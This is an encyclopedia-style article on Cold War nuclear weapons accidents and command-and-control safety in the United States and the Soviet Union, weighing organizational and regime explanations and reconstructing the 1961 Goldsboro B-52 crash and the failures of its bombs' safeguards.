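# Nuclear weapons accidents and command-and-control safety in the United States and the Soviet Union

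## How nuclear weapons were kept safe and under command

A nuclear weapon accident, which the American military calls a "broken arrow", is an unplanned event that involves a nuclear weapon but creates no risk of war, such as a crash, a fire, the loss of a weapon or a release of radioactive material. The United States and the Soviet Union both had such accidents during the Cold War, as well as failures of command, in which warning systems gave false alarms of attack or crews came close to firing weapons without a leader's order. As far as is publicly known, no accident on either side set off a nuclear explosion. Some of these events were near-misses, in which several safeguards failed and only the remaining ones, or luck, prevented a catastrophe.

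Scholars disagree about what caused mistakes in handling nuclear weapons. Some point to how each state was ruled, particularly whether anyone outside the military could ask questions. Others think any large military organization would have made much the same mistakes. Still others blame the rivalry between the two countries, which kept thousands of weapons ready to fire within minutes.

### Who held the weapons

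In the United States, a civilian agency and the armed services shared responsibility for nuclear weapons. The civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, designed and built the warheads through its laboratories, and its weapons work later passed to the Department of Energy. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear components. Sandia, in New Mexico, did most of the remaining engineering, including much of the work on safety. Among the armed services, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated the bombers and the land-based long-range missiles, the Navy operated the missile submarines, and Army and Air Force units in Europe held shorter-range weapons. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, collected and assessed warnings of missile attack.

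The Soviet Union formally divided the work in a similar way. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a cover name for the nuclear industry ministry, designed and produced warheads. The 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry stored and maintained them. The Strategic Rocket Forces, founded in 1959, operated the land-based long-range missiles, while Long-Range Aviation flew the bombers and the Navy ran the submarines.

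### Safety, security and control

Specialists divide what people often call nuclear weapons "safety" into safety, security and control. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, uses "safety" only for preventing accidental detonation or the release of radioactive material. Security means preventing unauthorized physical access, and control means preventing unauthorized use. A burning bomber is a safety problem, an intruder at a depot is a security problem, and an officer with authorized access who decides to fire a weapon without orders is a control problem.

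The panel added that a measure taken for one of these affects the other two, and not always for the better. Thorough manuals and training courses for military crews were good for safety, for example, but in 1961 William Stevens, a safety engineer at Sandia, feared that they could also teach a disloyal crew member too much about how the weapons worked. He recommended fewer details and fewer copies, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

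*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never detonate in any other circumstances. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem. Engineers and commanders can often improve one side only by making the other worse.

In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia wanted to add a switch to ballistic missile warheads that would close only when the warhead sensed it was in flight, so that an accident on the ground could not arm it. According to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Weaver, the Army resisted because the extra part could break and turn an ordered wartime strike into a dud. Pride also played a part. Sandia staff had called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied, according to Stevens, that they had no "goof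 off" personnel.

The same conflict ran through the chain of command. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons, under stated conditions, if there was no time to reach him. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that from Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's as many as seven senior commanders held launch authority of this kind. Delegation served the "always" side well, since killing the president would no longer paralyse the force. But a commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to issue a valid order, so he can also issue an invalid one that looks genuine to everybody below him. Technical barriers could not help much, because a lock whose code only the president's staff held would have defeated the purpose of delegating. The "never" side therefore depended mostly on the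 integrity of these few officers. Because of this problem, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, which conflicts with the other two.

### From separate cores to sealed pits

Until the late 1950s, the fissile core of an American weapon, the material that sustains the nuclear chain reaction, was kept in a separate container, so anyone could check by looking that the weapon was safe. A crew inserted the core only shortly before use, in some bombs after take-off. A bomb without its core could fall, burn or even detonate its conventional explosive without producing a nuclear yield. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes such weapons as inoperable while the material was elsewhere. Accidents were common. Weaver counts five in 1950, all involving aircraft, and over 30 more accidents and incidents in the following decade. He writes that, with removable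 cores, they carried no risk of a nuclear detonation.

Keeping the cores separate took time and labour, because people had to store and guard them, bring them to the aircraft and insert them. The weapons also needed constant upkeep. Commanders had tolerated this while they expected long warning of an attack. Designers then produced the sealed-pit weapon, whose fissile material is permanently built in, so crews store and carry it fully assembled. The first sealed-pit warhead went into production in 1957. Sandia National Laboratories kept staff at the nation's weapon storage sites until 1960, when the new weapons reduced the need for constant maintenance. Its engineers spoke of a "wooden bomb" that could lie in the stockpile for years, like a plank, and still be ready.

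This change ended the old protection, because the core could no longer be kept somewhere else. Safety now depended on switches and other devices inside the weapon that kept electrical energy away from the parts that would detonate the weapon. A 1987 Sandia history, which the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes, says that separation had provided safety in a "visible and almost absolute manner". The new devices did not provide absolute safety, and although an officer could see that a bomb had no core in it, he could not see whether a circuit would work as intended after a crash.

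Senior officials were slow to understand this. When Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reassured the British prime minister about weapons safety in early 1958, neither knew that the design was changing. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that their assurances did not cover the new weapons. He also warned that a crash could now scatter plutonium well beyond the blast of the conventional explosive, so that people might have to leave their homes. The Joint Chiefs answered that "four separate control mechanisms" guarded against a nuclear detonation and made the risk a "negligible factor". In August a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Such confidence is justified only if the mechanisms fail independently, because if one crash can defeat several of them together, four may give little more protection than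 one.

In a weapon with a built-in core, fissile material sits close to high explosive. If a bullet, an impact or a fire sets off that explosive, it will most likely do so at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation starting at any one point of the explosive is extremely unlikely to produce a nuclear yield. The 1968 criterion, which the Drell panel reprinted, requires that the chance of a yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT in such a detonation not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design itself must meet this criterion, without a special safing device.

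The conventional explosive in a one-point-safe weapon can still detonate and spread plutonium over the surrounding land. The weapon can also produce a nuclear explosion if it arms itself by mistake and its electrical system fires the explosive as designed.

### Alert, and the percentages

American planners accepted a design that gave up the surest protection there was because they feared a surprise attack. Soviet bombers, and later missiles, might destroy SAC's aircraft on the ground and kill the leadership in Washington before anyone could respond. Curtis LeMay, who then led SAC, argued as early as 1950 that senior officers had to be able to act if Washington was destroyed. On this view, a bomber that needed an hour of preparation would be destroyed before it could take off, and an unready force gave the enemy a reason to strike first. A 1958 Joint Chiefs paper held that part of SAC must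 stay "on continual alert status fully armed". SAC kept loaded bombers beside the runways and, until 1968, flew others around the clock in what it called airborne alert.

Both sides knew that an arsenal a single strike could destroy was a poor deterrent. But guarding against such a strike meant that assembled weapons spent far more time in aircraft, on roads and near fuel, where accidents happen. The Drell panel later judged that Cold War programmes had put military requirements first and that safety "was not viewed with the same urgency".

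Sandia's study of February 1959, with advice from Los Alamos and Livermore, was the first systematic attempt to address this. Stevens called it the Atomic Energy Commission's "first manifesto" on nuclear safety. Its main author was apparently Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist who had to collect his accident data from reluctant armed services. Carlson treated the sealed-pit weapon as a "new species" and examined the ways it might go off: the launch of an armed bomb or missile, an "overzealous" officer, or a spontaneous malfunction. He put the probability of a spontaneous malfunction, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. The National Security Archive published the study in 2014.

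Carlson concluded that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because a country could have absolute safety only if it accepted useless weapons. He admitted that this was an uncomfortable thought. Beyond the immediate deaths, he warned, an accident might cause public and diplomatic anger that forced the country to cut its nuclear readiness. Worse, it might be "mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war", which would make it a problem for the warning system as well as a local disaster.

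In a letter of the same month, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, called an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and asked for "a point of balance" between safety on one hand and reliability and quick reaction on the other. He and Carlson approached the question from opposite sides and agreed that there was a tradeoff, but they disagreed about how much anyone knew about it.

Estimates of the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion were not very good, because they rested on assumptions and too few weapons had been in accidents to supply a real statistic. Weaver describes an early Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as readily as major natural disasters. From this it derived a ceiling of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. A second study gave a probability of one in ten million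 for a single weapon over its whole life in storage. When it assumed that weapons were loaded onto aircraft, the chance of an explosion within a decade rose to one in five for a hydrogen bomb, and an explosion became certain for an atomic bomb. The jump between storage and aircraft is probably the most useful part of these figures. By the late 1960s, officials could not always tell whether a given probability referred to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

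Carlson asked for a uniform Pentagon policy covering all hazards together and a channel for telling the Atomic Energy Commission about every accident. The commission designed the weapons, but in 1959 it had no assured way of learning what happened to them. A sequel, the Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), examined weapon systems kept at maximum readiness and paid more attention to deliberate misuse. It recommended the "two-man rule", under which no individual would ever have access to a weapon alone.

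### From sensor to launch crew

Readiness to fire is of little use without warning of an attack, and American warning improved in steps. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives these approximate warning times.

| American sensor | Available from | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radars facing the Soviet Union | early 1960s | 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars watching for submarine missiles | mid-to-late 1960s | 3 to 7 minutes |
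| Satellites that detect the heat of a launch | about 1970 | 25 to 30 minutes |

Radar can detect a missile only after it climbs above the horizon, but a satellite can detect the missile's engine flame almost immediately. Satellites therefore doubled the warning time for land-based missiles, which took about half an hour to arrive. They added little warning for missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast, because the flight was so short.

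The sensors reported to NORAD, which from 1972 linked them in a computer network at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Officers there had to judge whether the data showed an attack, a test or a fault. The same data went to SAC headquarters and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. SAC could order its crews to start their engines as a precaution. The Pentagon centre would confer with senior officials and, if the threat still appeared real, contact the president. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the president can order nuclear use. The order would then go to the bomber, missile and submarine crews, who had to verify it before acting.

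These steps took up most of the half hour. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. A submarine attack would give only that much warning in total, so planners kept returning to the ideas of giving commanders launch authority and putting command posts aboard aircraft.

The Soviet warning chain was broadly similar to the American one. Radars and, from the early 1980s, Oko satellites sent data to a warning centre, which reported to the General Staff and through it to the political leadership. Soviet leaders had no more time to respond than American ones, and less if the missiles came from submarines or from Western Europe.

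SAC could launch bombers on a doubtful warning because they would turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to go on. The European Leadership Network (2025) quotes a description of the bomber force that says it "will, as the name depicts, FAIL SAFE" if the order never arrives. Ballistic missiles could not be recalled, so as they took over more of the bombers' task, leaders had to make the irreversible decision earlier, at launch, when they knew least.

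### When to fire back

A government that believes it is under missile attack can respond at three different points, and each asks for a different kind of evidence.

Launch on warning means firing missiles once sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. It saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but a fault in the sensors, or a mistake by the people reading them, can be enough to start a nuclear war. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but officers recognized the report as false.

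A government can instead wait for the first warheads to explode and launch what it has left while others are still on their way. This rules out most false alarms, because a computer fault cannot mimic the destruction of a city or base. But the government loses some of its forces, and perhaps its leaders, and still has very little time to decide. American officials often used the phrase "launch under attack" for a launch in the middle of an enemy strike, but some used it for a launch before any enemy warhead had exploded. The arms-control scholar Bruce Blair argued that adding such an option to war plans in the late 1970s weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was real.

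The third option is to retaliate only after absorbing the attack. It is much safer against error than the other two because nobody has to decide within minutes and a false warning cannot trigger a launch. It works only if enough weapons survive, along with someone entitled to give the order. Submarines at sea met the first condition fairly well. To address the second, the Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s, a partly automatic system that the National Security Archive traces to fear of an American strike on the leadership. If contact with the leaders had ceased and nuclear explosions had occurred on Soviet territory, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the missiles in their silos. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The drawback is that the decision to retaliate would rest with those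 few officers, who would depend on the system's equipment to determine whether their government had been destroyed.

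## Two explanations for safety failures: organizations and political regimes

Most scholarly explanations for failures in nuclear weapons safety focus on either organizations or political regimes. Sociologists have studied how large organizations handle dangerous technology, regardless of who governs the country. Political scientists have studied how rulers get their information and who can punish officials for hiding it.

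### Why accidents might be normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. By "normal" he meant that such accidents result from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson 2011) clearly defines interactive complexity and tight coupling, although it rejects much of Perrow's theory. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly changes the others, leaving little time or slack to correct a mistake. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff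 can usually take their time to fix a problem in one office. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so the effects of a breach spread at once but are easy to understand. Perrow worried about systems with both properties, because small faults can combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone works out what is wrong.

He also distrusted the usual remedy of adding backups, because each extra safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan contained a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

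### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. A Berkeley group around the political scientist Todd La Porte studied organizations that did hazardous work for years with very few disasters, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. These studies led to high-reliability theory, which holds that well-designed organizations can run hazardous systems almost without serious failure. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier 2011) looks back on the group's work.

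High-reliability theorists accept that people are not perfectly rational, but they hold that organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", as the political scientist Scott Sagan puts it. *High reliability organizations*, an online essay on this research, quotes Sagan and lists the features the theorists thought made this possible. Leaders put safety first and consistently tell everyone so. Several people or devices do the same job, so that one can catch another's error; on an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. The people closest to a danger may act on it without asking, and even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Strong training and a shared culture keep these local decisions in line with what commanders want. Finally, the organization learns from near-misses and simulations, because it cannot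 risk learning from catastrophes.

The American armed services described their own handling of nuclear weapons in much the same way, citing layered safeguards, strict discipline and constant drills.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories. No American weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, but he found a long series of near-misses in formerly classified archives that the public had not known about.

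Sagan set out the reasoning again in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a published debate with Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who expected nuclear states to look after their weapons because they had every incentive to. Sagan called the United States a "tough test" of his argument because its military was highly professional and under strong civilian control, so any organizational problems found there were likely to be worse elsewhere. He agreed with Perrow that large arsenals are complex and that their owners deliberately make them tightly coupled to ensure prompt retaliation. He added the role of politics inside the organization, where commands, units and individual officers have their own interests, which often differ from the country's interest in safety.

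Sagan's account of the bombers over Thule, in Greenland, combines both parts of the argument. The United States had a radar station there to detect Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, SAC would not know whether a communications link had failed or a Soviet attack had destroyed the base. NORAD therefore installed sensors to report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted certainty and a source of warning under its own control, so it also kept a B-52 from the airborne alert force, armed with hydrogen bombs, circling above the base to see whether the station was still standing. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters considered that the bomber might crash and its bombs explode. Such an explosion would have silenced the radar and left evidence of a nuclear detonation at the base, just as a Soviet attack would have. One of these bombers did crash near Thule in January 1968,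 without a nuclear explosion. Civilian officials ended airborne alert that year, but SAC kept planning to fly armed bombers over the station in future crises.

The B-52 was meant as an independent check on the other sources of warning, but one crash could have made them all give false information at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards assumed to be independent. The problem matters just as much for the switches inside a bomb, as the Goldsboro crash of 1961 showed. Sagan thought organizations tended to add such backups for poor reasons. After an accident they need to be seen doing something, and a new layer of protection often brings some unit more money, staff or independence.

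People's interests also hinder learning. When something goes wrong, senior officers have good reason to blame the operator, because this clears them of responsibility and dismissing one person is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about incidents when they can. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators came after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Sagan reports that the relevant procedures did not change and that commanders repeated accident-prone operations during the October 1973 alert. A strong organizational culture, which high-reliability theorists consider a safeguard, can make this worse if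 it teaches people to guard the organization's reputation and dismiss outsiders.

### What the near-misses prove

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the near-misses Sagan studied can be read as evidence of luck or of how well defended the weapons were. High-reliability scholars preferred the second reading, reasoning that an organization that handles so much danger with so few disasters must be doing something right. La Porte also complained that Sagan had made their work into a bolder theory than they had offered. He said they had described how certain organizations operated and had never promised that copying them would prevent accidents.

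Perrow did not change his position either. *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, a 2009 rejoinder to him, reports his view that such accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. This view is hard to test, because a disaster confirms it and a long period without one can be taken to mean that the disaster has not happened yet. Sagan's additions are easier to check, because researchers can search the records for backups that caused trouble and for falsified reports.

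Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools mistakenly treat reliability and safety as the same thing. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause the harm people want to avoid. Dulac and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had touched down, so the software shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but the spacecraft crashed because its designers had overlooked how one would affect the other. An operator can also prevent an accident by departing from a procedure that does not fit the situation. High-reliability researchers praise such people as reliable, but Leveson would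 call their behaviour unreliable and safe.

This objection matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. A crew that fires promptly on every valid order is reliable, and it serves the "always" side of the always/never problem, but it will also fire and kill people when the order rests on a false warning. Training every officer to follow the procedure exactly can therefore strengthen a force and also make it more dangerous.

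Leveson and colleagues also think that both schools misclassify their examples. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers watched them in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather with little consequence. Such cases are poor evidence about a missile force that has half an hour to respond. Against Perrow, Leveson and colleagues note that he classed nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet in over sixty years none had detonated by accident, while mining, which he placed fairly low on his chart, has always been dangerous. This last comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts only nuclear explosions and leaves out crashes, fires and scattered plutonium. Leveson and colleagues also warn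 elsewhere against comparing accident rates for different hazards.

Their most useful point is that engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled a system will be. Backups are among the least effective ways to make something safe, and removing the hazard is usually better and cheaper. Early American bombs were protected in this way, because their cores were kept separate. Commanders gave up this protection for readiness, so the accidents that followed were "normal" only given the decision to store and fly assembled weapons. Sagan started from a different argument but reached a similar conclusion. He wanted the United States and Russia to keep small arsenals, with the warheads stored apart from the missiles and aircraft and under civilian control.

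Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found that the core arguments in the field's debates have changed little over the years, which suggests that the issues are still unresolved. For the superpowers, the disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Perrow, Sagan and Leveson would all expect safety problems when complicated weapons are kept ready to fire within minutes, and none of them would expect either country's political system to eliminate those problems.

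### The case for blaming the regime

However, Sagan concedes something to the regime explanation by choosing the United States as a tough test. It is a hard case for him only if civilian control reduces the dangers, and if it does, countries without it should do worse. Regime type means how a state is ruled, here mainly whether its rulers face elections, a legislature, courts and a free press.

In a democracy, people independent of the military can discover a hazard and press officials about it. A reporter can visit a crash site, a legislator can question a general and cut his budget, and a court can order an agency to release its documents. A committee of Congress, for example, published the Drell panel's report. An official who conceals a danger risks having someone else reveal it, and the concealment may then hurt him more than the original mistake. This gives him a reason to fix the problem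 while it is still small.

A Soviet officer who found a fault could report it only to superiors who controlled his career and perhaps his liberty, and who had superiors of their own to please. If everyone softened the news a little, the leadership could receive a reassuring report about a dangerous weapon, and no newspaper or court would correct it. A ruler can send informers to watch the officers, but informers may also withhold bad news if the person they work for doesn't want to hear it.

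Writing about newer nuclear states in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan argued that rulers who fear a coup tend to promote officers for loyalty rather than skill. He also thought secret weapons programmes were less safe, because without public debate nobody challenges narrow military and bureaucratic interests.

The regime explanation depends on outsiders being able to notice failures. When a bomber crashes on a farm, the neighbours know about it. People outside an underground warning centre can't see a faulty circuit inside it, and the press in a democracy may know almost as little about it as the press in a dictatorship. So if regime type matters, it should matter most for crashes, fires and contamination, and least for warning systems and launch procedures.

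### Control without openness

The objection that a centralized party-state may be better at keeping its officers in line applies to control of nuclear weapons, not to their safety. American presidents authorized several senior commanders to launch nuclear weapons in an emergency. A ruling party that fears its own generals has strong reasons to keep such authority to itself, to have political officers and security police watch the armed forces, and to punish disobedience harshly. These measures can stop a disloyal officer, but they do not fix technical faults such as a bad switch.

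The argument has exceptions even on control. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Saddam Hussein, whose rule was as personal as any, gave officers advance authority to fire 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads at Israel if they believed Baghdad had been attacked with nuclear weapons. Losing contact with the capital might have convinced them that it had. Saddam feared that an attack would kill him before he could give the order, and Eisenhower had delegated authority out of much the same fear.

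Soviet leaders could not control every detail of how their orders were carried out, either. In 1962 the Kremlin badly wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but the construction crews laid out the sites as they always had at home, and American analysts recognized the patterns in aerial photographs. Nobody had disobeyed or lied to the leadership. The crews' routines were enough to give the missiles away, an organizational failure in a country where one might have expected the regime to explain everything.

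Democracies also keep many nuclear secrets. Their officials can classify an embarrassing fault as easily as a bomb design, and the officers at Malmstrom served in a democracy. Sagan (2004), in *Nuclear Dangers in South Asia*, found similar trouble in democratic India and in Pakistan, where the army ran the nuclear programme even under civilian prime ministers. At an Indian missile factory in 2001, a missile launched by accident during an official inspection, passed through the body of one official and injured five other workers. In Pakistan in 1998, intelligence officers wrongly told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the nuclear test site. Sagan chose these two incidents while defending a theory, and they do not prove that regimes make no difference, but they do show that elections are not enough to prevent such failures.

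### Personal rule and party rule

Dictatorships also differ a good deal. Svolik (2012) contrasts dictators who establish personal autocracy and hold power for decades with regimes where leaders change regularly under established rules, as in China when he was writing. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer describes personal rule as a system in which the leader dominates decisions at the expense of formal state institutions. She cites research that such leaders are more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons and less likely to get them. One plausible reason is that a leader who has weakened his ministries cannot easily learn from them why the project is failing.

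Personal rule can undermine safety, as it did in China under Mao Zedong. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a test missile carrying a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across the country. According to *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he knew the risks but believed the weapons programme needed a dramatic success to protect it from the radicals.

Stalin ruled the Soviet Union personally until his death in 1953. Later leaders depended more on their party colleagues, who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and on ministries and a General Staff with their own expertise. Nearly all the relevant Soviet cases come from these later decades, when an engineer might report a fault to his ministry and get it fixed without the public ever hearing of it. Soviet secrecy towards the public is therefore poor evidence of what officials told each other. The regime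 explanation is strongest where documents show that officials withheld bad news from their superiors, or that a known danger persisted because nobody outside the government could object.

### What to look for in the cases

The Cold War rivalry complicates any test of the two explanations because it pushed both countries to keep weapons ready, which could have produced similar accidents even if their organizations had few habits in common. The explanations lead to different expectations, but they can both be partly right, for instance if large organizations create the dangers and outside scrutiny determines how long those dangers last.

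| | If organizations are the main cause | If the regime is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Both countries suffer from unforeseen interactions, rigid routines and rivalry between units. | Soviet failures more often come from fear of superiors or promotion for loyalty. |
| Barriers | Backups share hidden weaknesses in both countries. | American weapons get better safety devices sooner; the Soviet Union may guard better against disobedient officers. |
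| Learning | Both militaries blame operators and repeat mistakes. | American commanders correct faults after outsiders expose them; Soviet faults last longer. |
| Disclosure | Both militaries hide what they can, including from their own superiors. | American hazards reach Congress and the press; Soviet ones stay secret until the regime weakens. |

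## The bomber crash at Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each had the explosive power of about 4 million tons of TNT (4 megatons). Neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion or contaminated the ground. Both had sealed pits, so only switches and other devices could prevent a detonation. Sandia engineers recovered most of both bombs and worked out which parts had operated, so the accident shows unusually clearly how several safeguards can fail together.

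When the Goldsboro crash returned to the news in 2013, some people thought the bombs had no cores. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) explained that they were confusing Goldsboro with a 1958 accident near Savannah, Georgia, which involved a different type of bomb.

### The flight

The bomber was on airborne alert over the Atlantic and the east coast. Bickelman (1961) travelled to the site for Sandia and reconstructed what happened in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. During refuelling over the ocean, the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The bomber's home base, Seymour Johnson, told the pilot to stay over the sea and burn off fuel. The leak then became a major rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes.

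The pilot still had control, so the base told him to land. At about 10,000 feet he began a practice approach, the usual way to check that a damaged aircraft would handle properly, but he lost control. The bomber had apparently lost all or part of a wing. Five of the eight men aboard got out alive. They said that when they left, both bombs were still in the aircraft and all the switches were at "safe".

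### The arming sequence

In wartime the crew would have prepared a Mark 39 in two ways. They would have pulled a lanyard, a cord running from the cockpit to the bomb, to remove the safing pins that held its arming rods in place. They would also have sent an electrical signal to turn the arm/safe switch inside the bomb to "arm". Once they released the bomb, the rest happened automatically:

1. The rods slid out as the bomb left the aircraft, which set off a small generator.
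2. The generator's pulse started a low-voltage battery and a timer, and the parachute opened.
3. Pressure switches closed after the bomb had fallen far enough.
4. After 42 seconds the timer fired a high-voltage battery.
5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in its nose gave the signal to fire. The detonators could receive their charge only if the arm/safe switch was at "arm".

The pins had to be pulled out sideways, so a simple fall would not remove them. But they were attached to lanyards fixed in the crew compartment, which let the crew arm a bomb from their seats. As the aircraft broke apart, the lanyards pulled the pins from both bombs, completing part of the arming process without any action by the crew.

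Bickelman and his colleagues found the parts in these conditions:

| Part | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts never armed |

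Weapon 1 landed upright under its parachute, with its nose about 18 inches into the sandy soil. It had gone through the whole automatic sequence. In an internal Sandia film quoted by Wellerstein, an engineer says, "When it hit the ground, it tried to fire." The arm/safe switch was still at "safe", so the charge did not reach the detonators.

A second switch, on the high-voltage side of the bomb, was also at "safe", but it was not an independent safeguard. It was built to move when the arm/safe switch passed it current, so if the arm/safe switch had been at "arm", the second switch would have moved to "arm" too.

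Weapon 2 came loose later, probably at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Its parachute mechanism operated, but the parachute stayed packed, and nobody knew why. The bomb dug a crater five feet deep and nine feet across and broke up underground. Its timer had run for only 12 to 15 of the required 42 seconds, so the high-voltage battery never fired.

People at the site first thought the bomb's conventional explosive had made the crater. Bickelman rejected this because the parts of the bomb were all together in the hole. According to a 1987 Sandia review quoted by Wellerstein, however, the explosive detonated on impact. Bickelman's account is more convincing because he was there during the recovery and based his conclusion on the position of the pieces. The recovery team never found the bomb's secondary, the part that produces most of its fusion energy. The secondary also contained highly enriched uranium,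 so the government bought the right to prevent anyone from digging there.

The indicator on Weapon 2's switch pointed to "arm", but engineers took the switch apart and found that its contacts had never reached the armed position. The impact had separated the rotating contacts from the shaft that moved them. The National Security Archive at first thought Weapon 2 had come closer to detonating than the other bomb. It corrected itself two days later, after hearing from Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had written a book on nuclear accidents.

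### The T-249 and the switch inside the bomb

According to Bickelman, the MC-772, the arm/safe switch inside the bomb, kept Weapon 1 from detonating. The National Security Archive instead credits a "T-249" switch set to "safe", and repeats this in its summary of fuller versions of the Sandia reports (2022). The T-249 was a control box in the aircraft, which Bickelman places in the navigator's compartment.

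To arm a bomb, one crew member first had to operate the T-380 "readiness switch" in the cockpit. The navigator could then use the T-249 control to send a 28-volt signal to the bomb's own switch. Safety experts had added the T-380 because they thought the T-249 alone made it too easy to arm a bomb. The rules required the crew to keep both controls sealed at "safe" during airborne alert.

Investigators found only fragments of the T-249 and could not tell from them how it had been set. Bickelman inferred from the condition of the bombs that both controls had been at "safe".

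The outcome was lucky, even though the crew followed the rules. The sealed controls protected the bombs against a careless or disloyal crew member, but they offered much less protection once the aircraft started to break up, because a torn cable might carry 28 volts to a bomb's switch without anyone touching a control. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, later judged such a short circuit credible.

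### Four safeguards and one crash

Three years before Goldsboro, the Joint Chiefs had relied on "four separate control mechanisms" to make an accidental detonation negligible. Suppose that each of four safeguards fails once in 100 accidents. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000,

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that the break-up of the aircraft removes three of them at once. Only the fourth is left, and it still fails once in 100 times, so the chance of a detonation in such a crash is 1 in 100. This is a million times greater, although no individual safeguard has become less reliable.

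The mistake is multiplying the original figures. Each figure after the first should be the chance that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones already have. On Weapon 1, the later steps were almost certain once the pins and rods were out, because each step started the next. This is a common-cause failure, so a fifth device that the same crash could defeat would hardly have helped.

The figure of 1 in 100 is only an example, and the real safeguards were probably weaker than it suggests even before the crash. Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* reports that Jones counted four safeguards and thought two did not work in the air. An online discussion of the accident, *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, lists one that did not work in the air and two that the break-up defeated. A device that works only on the ground should not count towards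 the safety of a flying bomber, so even with independent failures, the calculation would start from 1 in 10,000 on Bateman's count or 1 in a million on the other. In both accounts, a single switch was the last remaining safeguard.

### What officials said, and how close it was

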